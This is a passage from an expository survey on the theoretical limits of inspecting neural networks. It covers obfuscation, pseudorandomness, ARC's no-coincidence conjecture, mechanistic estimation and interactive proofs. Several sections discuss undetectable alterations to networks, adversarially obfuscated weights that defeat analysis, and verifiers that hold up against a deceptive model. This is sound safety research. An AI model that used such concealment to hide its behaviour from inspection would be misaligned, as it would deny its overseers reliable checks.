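The general argument needs a fairly small circuit for which changing the output on any one of exponentially many inputs would change whether the circuit has the property. Combining this circuit with those from step 1 has the same effect as counting odd and even did in the simple case. If a counterexample of this kind exists, circuits of subexponential size can decide satisfiability, which most theorists think is impossible. The argument covers every property that depends only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when satisfiability is easy, but they have not proved this for all properties.

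In *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (2021), Chapman and Williams call the original hypothesis a major open problem but prove versions of it for weaker readers. Suppose the reader is a circuit with a constant number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that such a circuit needs exponentially many gates to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Now take any property of what circuits compute, along with a circuit C1 that has it and a circuit C2 that lacks it. For each string y, one can write down a circuit that works out whether y contains an odd number of 1s, then behaves like C1 if it does and like C2 if it doesn't. A reader that could decide the property could therefore also decide whether y contains an odd number of 1s, so a shallow reader of feasible size cannot decide the property.

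This applies even to the property "outputs 1 when all its inputs are 0", because the reader lacks the computational power to run the circuit. If TC0 is weaker than P, as most theorists believe, the same argument applies to a transformer that has to judge circuits in a single pass. It does not apply to a polynomial-time reader, which can count the 1s in y.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker kind of obfuscation that their impossibility proof does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator is a randomized polynomial-time program that rewrites a circuit without changing its outputs. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient reader who sees a rewritten version of one can tell which circuit it came from with a probability noticeably better than one half.

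A program can sum the numbers from 1 to n by adding them one at a time or by computing n(n+1)/2. We can write both methods as circuits for n up to some limit and add useless gates to the smaller circuit until the sizes match. After obfuscation, no efficient reader can tell which method the programmer used. Interpretability researchers want to find this kind of fact about a network.

A short argument establishes what else the obfuscator hides:

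1. Suppose that a reader can efficiently work out some fact from the rewritten version of a circuit A.
2. Let B be any circuit of the same size that computes the same function. To an efficient reader, rewritten versions of A and B look alike, so the reader's method also has to work on the rewritten version of B. Otherwise, its success or failure would tell them apart.
3. Anyone who has B can run the obfuscator on it and then apply the reader's method. So the fact also follows efficiently from B.

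An obfuscated circuit therefore reveals only what a reader could efficiently compute from every circuit of the same size that computes the same function. This includes everything the reader could learn by querying the circuit. It also includes any secret like the one that separates P from P0, because every program equivalent to P reveals it.

Obfuscation can hide other secrets, such as a random password. Suppose a program's code contains a password, and the program outputs 1 for that password and 0 for every other input. A more careful programmer would write a second program that stores only g(password), where g is a one-way function, and compares g(x) with this value for each input x. If g never gives two inputs the same value, the two programs compute the same function. An efficient reader cannot recover a random password from the second program, so by the argument above, the obfuscated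 version of the first program hides the password too, provided that the two programs have the same size.

Indistinguishability obfuscation may not protect the secrets in a circuit if one-way functions don't exist. If P = NP, for example, an obfuscator could simply replace each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of at most the same size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit involves problems in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which would all be solvable in polynomial time. Equivalent circuits of the same size would become identical, so nobody could tell which was the original. But anyone could also recover the password from a password-checking circuit by solving for an input on which it outputs 1.

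Cryptographers spent years looking for an obfuscator that they had good reason to trust. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, write that all earlier constructions depended on new assumptions made for the purpose, and that cryptanalysts broke several of these. Their own construction works for all circuits of polynomial size and relies on four assumptions from older research:

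- Diffie–Hellman in paired groups. In each of two number systems that a certain map connects, given g^x and g^y for random x and y, the value g^(xy) looks like a random element.
- Learning with errors. Take a list of secret numbers and add them up many times, each time with different known coefficients. If every sum contains a small random error, the results look like random numbers.
- Learning parity with noise. The results still look random if most of the sums are exact and a small random fraction are completely wrong.
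- Local pseudorandom generators. Some function stretches a random string into a longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

The construction needs these assumptions to hold even against attackers with subexponential running time, a stronger condition than cryptographers usually require. A large quantum computer would break the first assumption by using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm to compute discrete logarithms. Still, all four have withstood long study, which is much better evidence than the earlier constructions had.

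### Shallow circuits and random-looking behaviour

The worst-case results in the previous section do not rule out that almost all networks are easy to analyze. Cryptography, however, needs problems that are hard on random instances, so it can provide systems that are hard to analyze nearly every time someone builds one.

A pseudorandom function is a keyed program whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If the key is chosen at random, an efficient tester that queries the program cannot tell it from one that flips coins for each new input and remembers the results, even if the tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced the idea in the 1980s and showed how to build such functions from one-way functions. A program of a few thousand bits can therefore have an output table that efficient testers cannot tell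 from a random one, and they cannot find the short description that reproduces it.

Shallow circuits can compute some functions like this. Naor and Reingold's *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions* describes examples in TC0, the class of shallow threshold circuits that also contains everything a transformer can compute in a single pass. In one version, the key is a list of secret numbers, one for each input bit. The program multiplies the numbers whose bits are 1, then raises a fixed number g to that product, using arithmetic modulo a large prime. Both steps reduce to multiplying long lists of numbers, which threshold circuits can do in a constant number of layers if they contain enough precomputed values. The outputs look random if the Diffie–Hellman assumption holds, and a similar construction relies on the difficulty of factoring. These shallow circuits would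 be enormous, so the result matters mainly as proof that they exist.

Under the same assumptions, no efficient general test can recognize the functions that small, shallow threshold circuits compute, even from a function's complete table. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) explains this in connection with a barrier that Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich discovered in complexity theory. A test that ran in time polynomial in the table's length, flagged every function with such a circuit, and left a reasonable share of all functions unflagged could tell pseudorandom functions computed by these circuits from random ones. This is impossible if the pseudorandom functions are secure against attackers with that much time.

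Quantum computers could also break Naor and Reingold's functions. In *Information Loss Is All You Need*, Qian (2026) claims a replacement in TC0 that would withstand quantum computers, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. The replacement is a weak pseudorandom function, meaning that the tester sees outputs for random inputs it cannot choose. The program combines a secret list of numbers with the input and rounds the results, and the information lost in rounding protects the secret.

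Qian concludes from this that no efficient method can learn certain networks with two hidden layers from random examples, even if the examples contain no errors. The number of examples needed to determine the secret grows only in proportion to its length, so the only obstacle to finding it by exhaustive search is the amount of computation. The proof is new and very long, so the claim needs independent checking.

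Pseudorandomness limits what testers can learn, but a reader who has the program's code can see the key and knows that the outputs aren't coin flips. Readers can still be unable to answer a different question, even about a shallow circuit. Suppose a local generator G turns 1,000 bits into 2,000, and a circuit outputs 1 when G(x) equals some fixed string y. The circuit needs only a few layers, because each bit of G(x) depends on only a few bits of x, and one large AND gate can combine the comparisons.

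If y is an output of G, the circuit outputs 1 on some input. If y is a series of coin flips, the circuit almost certainly never outputs 1, because G has at most 2^1000 outputs and there are 2^2000 possible strings. A reader who could tell whether the circuit ever outputs 1 could therefore tell G's outputs from coin flips, which the assumption about G rules out. So for typical choices of y, even someone who knows what every gate does cannot find out whether the circuit ever outputs 1.

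### From obfuscated programs to trained networks

Circuits can be translated into networks, so if the assumptions hold, there are networks whose original form no efficient reader can recover. Cryptographers have also proved, under similar assumptions, that someone can alter certain kinds of network in a way no efficient inspection can detect.

These results concern networks that someone deliberately built or changed. An obfuscator makes random choices of its own and follows a procedure designed to prevent leaks. No theorem shows that ordinary training does anything similar. Obfuscation also slows programs down. Jain and colleagues guarantee a polynomial running time, but a large language model rewritten with their construction would be far too slow to use. A developer is therefore unlikely to end up with an obfuscated network by accident.

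Trained networks may still be unreadable, though. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides which of several equivalent programs was the original, and one of these may have been easy to read, but a trained network may never have had a readable original. Wolfram could see no mechanism in trained grids that nobody had obfuscated.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would behave catastrophically, even if it has never done so in a test. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher who says he does not speak for the whole organization concedes that if someone adversarially obfuscated a model's weights, standard analysis of the finished weights "would be hopeless in the worst case".

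He describes indistinguishability obfuscation as hiding everything about an algorithm except its input-output behaviour. That is too strong if it means the code reveals only what queries would, since P and P0 show that the code of some programs always reveals more. His concession doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because hiding the original method is already a problem for anyone who needs to find it.

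ARC proposes monitoring the training. An observer would record each new structure as training adds it to the weights, then pass this information as "advice" to a program that estimates how often the finished model will fail. The researcher believes this monitoring is necessary for inspection methods that hold up against an adversary. A game player trained by self-play has a short training program, but it takes too long to run to be useful by itself. In this case, he suggests the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

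Obfuscation theorems don't rule this out. They concern readers who see only the rewritten program. Someone who watched a programmer write the n(n+1)/2 circuit and then obfuscate it knows which method it uses. Training is harder to follow. Each step slightly changes up to billions of weights, and the network halfway through training is another large set of weights. No theorem guarantees that the changes are easier to understand than the trained network. The researcher calls this part of the plan half-baked and writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

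ARC's method also requires information about how a model was trained. A regulator who receives a finished model, or a member of the public who downloads one, has only the weights. They would need the developer to monitor the training or keep a record of it, and a way to check that the record belongs to the model they have.

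## Whether every surprising behaviour has a checkable explanation

An explanation can be hard to find but easy to check. But a short explanation may not exist. Most complexity theorists think that some true claims of the form "this Boolean circuit never outputs 1" have no short proof.

Trying every input always settles whether a circuit never outputs 1, but the record is exponentially long. Some circuits allow a much shorter argument. If the last gate computes "A and not A", for instance, one line is enough. If every circuit that never outputs 1 had a polynomial-length certificate that a single polynomial-time checker could confirm, NP would equal coNP. This is because every problem in coNP translates into the question of whether some circuit never outputs 1, so its yes-answers would have checkable certificates as well as its no-answers.

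Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they do, then for any checker and any polynomial limit on length, some circuits never output 1 but have no certificate within the limit that the checker accepts. This applies to ordinary mathematical proofs too, because a computer can quickly check a proof written out in full. Some true statements of the form "this circuit never does X" would therefore have only enormously long proofs. Like other statements about growth, this result doesn't identify which circuits lack short proofs, or whether any trained network is among them. A checker who can also question the person making the claim can do better than one who only reads a text.

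### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians often believe statements that nobody has proved. For example, nobody knows how to prove that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, but hardly anyone doubts it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers justifies such confidence with the principle that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11 per cent of the decimals of π were 3s, there would have to be some explanation, and nobody has seen any sign of one.

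A reason in this sense can be weaker than a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes heuristic explanations, which give a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. For the digits of π, the best guess is that they behave like random digits, so each digit should appear a tenth of the time. Unlike a proof, this guess can be overturned if someone points out further structure.

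Some surprising facts have a good heuristic explanation but no proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but their only proof depends on strong, unproved forms of the Riemann hypothesis. So even if NP and coNP differ, every surprising fact about a circuit might still have a short heuristic explanation.

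### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated this hope as a mathematical conjecture in 2023 and published it in 2025. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so one can run the circuit backwards. An AND gate, unlike a NOT gate, is not reversible, because three different inputs give 0. *A computational no-coincidence principle* states the conjecture as follows.

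For a reversible circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. Then there is a polynomial-time program V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

1. For every C with property P, there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no advice string makes V accept.

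The advice string serves as the explanation, and V is the program that checks it. One can build a random circuit by stacking n² layers of n gates each, with random wires between layers. Each gate is picked at random from the 40,320 reversible gates with three input bits and three output bits.

P(C) would be an outrageous coincidence in such a circuit. Suppose that the circuit behaves like a random permutation, which assigns the possible outputs to the possible inputs in random order. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2^(−n) of giving an output that does too. If these events are roughly independent, the chance that none of them happens is

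(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We should expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is e^(−1024), or about 10^(−445).

That chance is tiny, but with n = 10, the 1,000 gates can be chosen in about 10^4605 ways, so a great many circuits should still have property P by luck. As n grows, the chance shrinks much faster than the number of circuits increases. With n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this kind, and each has a chance of about 10^(−455,000), so luck should produce none with property P.

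Some circuits have property P anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. The random-permutation model clearly doesn't fit this circuit, and the reason is easy to explain. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some such structure, and that there is always a short text from which V can detect it.

ARC settled on this odd-looking choice of circuits and property after simpler versions failed. It first considered ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the property of always outputting 1. Many natural ways of generating random circuits mostly produce circuits that ignore their input, so always outputting 1 isn't surprising. V also wouldn't need advice, since it could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if the output was always 1. The next version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits,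 and the property of never outputting all zeros. Sampling doesn't work for this property, because an all-zero output can be too rare to find. But these random circuits still don't behave like random functions, a problem that reversible circuits seem to solve.

### Why 99 per cent and not 100

If V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Any ordinary circuit C with n input bits can be turned into a reversible circuit C′ whose input is three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. If C(x) = 1, C′ leaves its input unchanged, and if C(x) = 0, it flips every bit of z. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when C(x) = 1, so C′ has property P exactly when C never outputs 1. (A footnote in ARC's post has this the wrong way round.) Any advice string that V accepted for C′ would then certify that C never outputs 1, and every such C would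 have a certificate.

ARC's researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, so their hopes depend on the remaining 1 per cent. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, explains the difference with random strings of bits. In a long random string, the share of zeros almost certainly lies between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent, but a few strings fall outside this range. V can similarly begin by counting the types of gate in a circuit, and accept any circuit with unusual proportions as "possibly structured". V only has to find a sign that the circuit is atypical in a way that could lead to property P.

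V will therefore accept many circuits that lack the property. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n different cases now matter, each with a 2^(−n) chance of violating property P, so about 37 per cent of such circuits have P by chance. There may be no further reason why they have it, but V still has to accept them. The fact that the first n bits never change must then be enough for V, so V will also accept the circuits of this kind that lack P.

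This limits how much the conjecture could help someone who wants to know whether a particular system is safe. In the section on reading code, an example circuit output 1 when a generator's output equalled a fixed string, and no efficient reader could tell whether that ever happened. If we put this circuit into the construction with x, y and z blocks, V can accept the result whether or not the property holds, just because almost no random circuit is built that way. So even if the conjecture is true, the advice could leave open whether the example circuit ever outputs 1.

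Similarly, obfuscation doesn't refute the conjecture, because the advice string can contain the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices, which V can use to repeat the obfuscation.

### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for random neural networks that could replace the reversible circuits. The coincidence is outrageous only if a network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Using an approximation for wide networks, they show that with suitably scaled random weights, this independence depends on the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. The function must not be a constant multiple of its input, and its average must be zero when the input follows the standard bell curve.

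The most common activation function, ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average output is about 0.4. This positive average makes the outputs for different inputs more alike as a network gets deeper. If two inputs are unrelated at one layer, their correlation is 0.32 at the next layer, then 0.49, then 0.60, approaching 1. Subtracting 0.4 from ReLU's output removes the effect. A correlation of 0.50 then falls to 0.43 at the next layer and 0.36 at the one after, approaching 0. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, also has an average output of 0.

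Dunbar and Aaronson state their conjecture for tanh networks with width n and depth proportional to log n. P(C) is now the property that no input of n values, each 1 or −1, gives an output whose n values are all negative. The rest of the conjecture stays the same, including the 99 per cent.

This property is too common, however. There are 2^n inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2^(−n), so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs are independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have none. V cannot accept all of these networks and also reject 99 per cent of random networks. Looking only at the first half of the output values would fix this, because the average network would then have 2^(n/2) inputs for which that half is all negative.

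Width may be a more serious problem. Dunbar and Aaronson prove only that the dependence between a network's outputs shrinks polynomially as width grows, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. They write that a network may need exponential width to match this. They don't take a position on whether their conjecture is true.

They also suggest that if ARC's original conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits "can be common" and probably exist inside AI models. That seems too strong, because the conjecture covers every circuit with property P and would be false even if only a tiny share of these very rare circuits lacked a short explanation.

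### Objections and replies

ARC's post says that many theoretical computer scientists should find the conjecture compelling, but its author concedes in the discussion under *a computational no coincidence principle* that many of them think it is false. One reader argues that the informal principle is almost certainly false too. Some patterns in mathematics hold for a very long time before they break, and Gödel's speed-up theorem implies that some statements have only astronomically long proofs. The reader thinks it would be strange if the two never happened together. Hilton replies that a reason need not be a proof, and that V doesn't have to treat the advice as a proof.

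The same reader then cites Wolfram's view, taking it to mean that some things are true and have no simpler explanation. The reader thinks arbitrary facts, such as a cellular automaton stopping after exactly 100 steps, far outnumber the facts that mathematicians find interesting. Hilton answers that one has to count such statements. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 statements. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck and need no explanation. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is too unlikely for luck to produce it anywhere among the statements of that length. The reader is not convinced and describes an arbitrary cellular automaton that takes 15,000 bits to specify and hasn't stopped after 15,000 steps. It may never stop, and for no particular reason. But Hilton's counting seems to cover this case too, because there are 2^15,000 descriptions of that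 length, and many of those automata may run forever. The counting also answers another reader, who expects that with enough chances something will eventually get lucky.

Hilton's counting argument convincingly shows that a large circuit with property P is very unlikely to be a product of luck. It doesn't show that whatever makes the circuit special can be described in a short text, or that a single program could recognize every kind of structure. The sceptical reader makes a related point, that any system for expressing heuristic reasons will have blind spots. ARC believes that none of them matter here, mainly because mathematicians have succeeded in explaining coincidences so far. That record may be biased, since mathematicians choose which questions to study.

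ARC has also experimented with small reversible circuits drawn at random from those with property P. According to the post's author, the reason each circuit had the property was obvious from the circuit itself. The author acknowledges that this doesn't settle the question for large circuits.

It may not be possible to prove or disprove the conjecture. One reader notes that a family of circuits with a proof that they all have property P wouldn't refute it, because the proof could serve as the advice. The author replies that someone might still show that every V misses some circuit with the property, without identifying the circuit. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

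Other work varies the conjecture or tests weaker forms. Before turning to circuits, ARC proved a no-coincidence principle for random graphs with far more triangles than expected, but Hilton considers this setting too simple to be interesting. In notes titled *refuting NCP*, a sceptic expects the principle to hold for many compressible systems for uninteresting reasons and to fail in general, but says the attempted counterexamples in the notes don't count. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that a further assumption would strengthen the conjecture's 99 per cent figure.

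### Competing with random sampling

The conjecture is only that advice exists, and a yes from V is of little practical use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to a goal it can test. The usual way to estimate a network's average output, or how often it does something dangerous, is to run it on random inputs and average the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, according to which an algorithm that works from the network's structure can always do at least as well.

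In more detail, an estimator receives the network's weights, an explanation at most about as long as the weights, and a tolerance ε. It has to meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its average squared error is no larger than that of 1/ε² random samples. For ε = 0.01, it therefore competes with 10,000 samples.
- It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

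The explanation could contain the answer, so ARC adds a randomly chosen second input called the context. The estimator has to give good estimates for most contexts, and a short explanation cannot list the answers for all of them.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a precise conjecture. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the idea as never assuming that behaviour one hasn't seen resembles behaviour one has seen. Its example is the problem of finding the average value of the Liouville function over the numbers up to 2^30. The function is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, which has three prime factors, so its value is −1.

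Suppose we want the average of 2^30 values, each +1 or −1, and we check 100 of them at random, finding 60 values of +1 and 40 of −1. A sampler would estimate the average as 0.2. A mechanistic estimator first assumes that the values are balanced and unrelated, so its initial estimate is 0. The 100 known values add only 20 to its estimate of the total, so its new estimate of the average is 20/2^30, or about 0.00000002. If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically around 0.00003 away from 0, while an estimate from 100 samples is typically off by about 0.1. In that case, the mechanistic estimate is about 3,000 times as accurate.

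It could also be badly wrong, because mathematicians have proved that the values balance out in the long run but not that they are unrelated. ARC claims that if such an assumption fails, someone can give a reason, which the estimator can then use as advice. This claim applies the no-coincidence principle to errors in estimates.

Knowing a system's structure helps most with rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is 10^(−18), so seeing it once by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows about the three failures can estimate each separately, with about three million runs altogether, and multiply the results.

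In other cases, an estimator that uses an explanation can at best match sampling. A network might have 100 input bits but depend only on the first ten, and output 1 for about 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations for no particular reason. Even with an explanation showing that only ten bits matter, the estimator still has to go through the combinations. ARC therefore aims only to match sampling in general, though it expects to do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

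This standard is weaker than the earlier one because the estimator doesn't have to check its explanation. ARC argues that checking isn't necessary if the explanation comes from monitoring training, as in the previous section's plan. Otherwise, the estimator might take longer by a factor as large as the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible for real models.

ARC expects the explanation to be a formal object that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It aims to find an algorithm that answers particular questions about a network, such as how often it fails. Even complete success would not show whether people can understand the network themselves.

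### Results for random networks

The clearest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain layered networks from earlier sections, when their weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate such a network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network on any input.

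For a single ReLU unit whose input follows the standard bell curve, a formula gives the exact average output, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Sampling takes some 340,000 runs to get within about 0.001 of this figure. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its sum also nearly follows a bell curve. Wu and colleagues describe the values in each layer by their averages, how much they vary, how they vary together, and higher cumulants, which measure departures from the bell curve. They calculate these layer by layer up to the output. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but gives a better estimate.

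Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach an error of about ε. In a network of width n and fixed depth, each run uses about n² weights per layer, so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials and that ε is small enough for sampling to need at least about n² runs. The guarantee is an average over random weights, so the method may fail on particular networks.

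The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also tested its estimation method on ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. The method beat sampling across compute budgets spanning a factor of about ten million, and in some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that it does even better on rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as N sample runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with less than 30 per cent error. Sampling would usually see no such event in N runs. On hardware, the method was often slower than sampling because ARC hadn't optimized the code.

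The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes similar methods for other random problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas with three-option clauses. Very deep networks are harder, and nobody has matched sampling for random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width. ARC has also run a public competition to estimate the average activity of each unit in 32-layer networks. Pepper's *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (2026) describes one entry.

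Random weights are the easy case for this approach because they contain no structure to explain, so these estimators need no advice. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and a method that keeps only the low-order ones would miss them. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each training step, which ARC doesn't have yet. By late 2025, it had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It also studies very small networks in which all the weights are trained.

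ARC hopes that everything a trained network does has a good explanation, and that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director considers the first very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He sees about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

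## Checking a claim about a computation without following it

Even a true claim that has no certificate of feasible length can be open to checking if the checker may ask questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker who runs in polynomial time and can flip coins. They exchange messages, and the checker then accepts or rejects the claim. The exchange has to meet two conditions:

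- Completeness. If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the checker with high probability.
- Soundness. If the claim is false, no prover can convince the checker, however powerful or devious, except with a small probability.

According to lecture notes by Paul Beame, the idea arose twice in the 1980s. László Babai wanted to generalize NP, and Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff needed it for cryptography.

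The checker needs both the coins and the conversation. Without coins, the prover could predict every question and write down the whole exchange in advance, which would be an ordinary certificate. A checker that has coins but can't ask questions can only use them to check a certificate. The class of problems checkable this way is called MA, and many theorists suspect that it is no larger than NP.

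### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol lets a prover convince a checker of the value of a sum that has far too many terms to add up. A small example uses whole numbers modulo 101, which means that we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Let g(x, y) = xy + x. At (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), g has the values 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the sum is 3. The checker can confirm this by calculating g at only one point:

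1. The prover adds up over y but leaves x open, and sends the result, g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 3X.
2. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for X and gets 0 + 3 = 3, as claimed. The checker then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and now expects g(5,0) + g(5,1) to be 3 · 5 = 15.
3. The prover sends g(5,Y) = 5Y + 5.
4. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for Y and gets 5 + 10 = 15, as expected. The checker picks another random number, say 7, and works out 5 · 7 + 5 = 40.
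5. The checker calculates g(5,7) = 35 + 5 = 40. The numbers agree, so the checker accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. Sending 3X would fail the first test, so the prover has to send something else, such as 4X. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and 4X equals 3X only at 0. Unless the checker picks 0, the prover has another false claim to defend. If the checker picks 5, the prover has to defend 20 instead of the true value, 15. Sending 10Y + 5 would pass the next test, because 5 + 15 = 20, but 10Y + 5 equals the true polynomial, 5Y + 5, only at 0. If the checker then picks 7, the prover's polynomial gives 75, but the checker computes that g(5,7) is 40 and rejects the claim.

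A false claim passes only if one of the two random numbers hits the single point where the false line meets the true one. The probability of this is at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. In *ZK Proofs*, Katz gives the general limit as the sum of the highest powers of each variable, divided by the size of the number system. Replacing 101 with a large enough prime makes the probability as small as one likes.

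The protocol saves no work with two variables. With 300 variables, the sum has 2^300 terms, but the checker needs only 300 rounds and one value of g.

We can turn logical formulas into such sums by writing "a and b" as a·b and "not a" as 1 − a. The lender's program from an earlier section, "x1 AND (x2 OR x3)", becomes x1·(x2 + x3 − x2·x3). This is 1 for the three combinations of inputs that lead to a loan and 0 for the other five, so its sum over all eight is 3. Sum-check can therefore prove how many inputs make a formula output 1, provided the prime is larger than the number of possible inputs. To prove that a formula never outputs 1, we prove that the sum is 0. The method extends to circuits if we add a variable for each gate.

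### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. *State of the Art Report* (2023) credits Adi Shamir with the proof, published in 1992, that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The converse was already known, so the two classes are equal.

PSPACE contains the polynomial hierarchy and the counting problems in #P. An interactive proof therefore exists for each of the earlier hard questions about networks, such as whether a small subnetwork matches the full network on every input. Interactive proofs also exist for computations that nobody knows how to shorten. Suppose 1,000 cells in a ring follow Rule 110 for 10^100 steps. The state of the ring is only 1,000 bits, so a prover who had worked out the final state could convince a bounded agent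 of it in a feasible number of messages.

But no such prover can exist, because nobody can carry out 10^100 steps. Similarly, an honest prover who uses sum-check directly to show that a circuit with 300 inputs never outputs 1 has to add up at least 2^300 terms. IP = PSPACE makes the checker's work feasible but not the prover's.

A checker can do even more with two provers who cannot talk to each other, much as a detective questions two suspects separately. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes such a protocol for any computation of T steps. The checker's work grows only as a power of log T, plus a term slightly larger than the length of the input.

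### Provers that could exist

An ordinary computer can act as the prover only if proving a result doesn't take vastly longer than computing it. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum 2017, first presented in 2008) gives a protocol with this property. In its example, a weak device hands a computation to a powerful server it doesn't trust. For a circuit with S gates, d layers and n inputs, the server's running time is polynomial in S, and the device needs about n steps times a factor polynomial in d and log S. The protocol is sound even against a server with unlimited computing power.

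The protocol works backwards through the circuit. The output equals a sum over the gates in the layer below, so sum-check reduces a claim about the output to a claim about that layer. Repeating this layer by layer leaves only a claim about the input, which the device can check itself without computing the values of the gates in between.

The savings are large only if the circuit has few layers for its size. The wiring must also be regular enough for a small program to describe, because the checker has no time to read the wiring itself. A single pass through a transformer roughly fits if we count the weights as part of the input, but the checker then has to read every weight, which for a short text takes nearly as long as running the network. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version in which the checker does the slow preparation once, before any inputs arrive. A long chain of thought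 fits less well, because each token depends on the previous one and the number of layers grows with the length of the text.

Neural networks also normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step, but sum-check needs exact arithmetic. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues) adapts the protocol to claims that a sum approximately equals some value. The further a false claim is from the truth, the more likely the checker is to detect it.

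Another approach is to train the prover. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models, which answer a question and then prove the answer to a fixed checking program. For example, a model might answer that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and give 53 = 212 − 159 as its proof. The checker confirms that the subtraction is correct and that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so none can be greater than 53.

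*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that soundness must hold against every possible prover, while the model only has to succeed on average over some distribution of inputs. A badly trained or deceptive model may therefore fail to prove its answers, but it is very unlikely to get a wrong one accepted. The verifier gets this strong guarantee without knowing anything about the model's weights, but it applies to only one answer at a time and only to problems with a known interactive proof.

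### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a prover knows how to colour the points of a diagram with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding such a colouring is NP-hard in general. The prover can show that one exists without giving it away:

1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random and puts the colour of each point in a sealed envelope. (A computer would use encryption.)
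2. The checker picks a line, and the prover opens the envelopes for the two points it joins.
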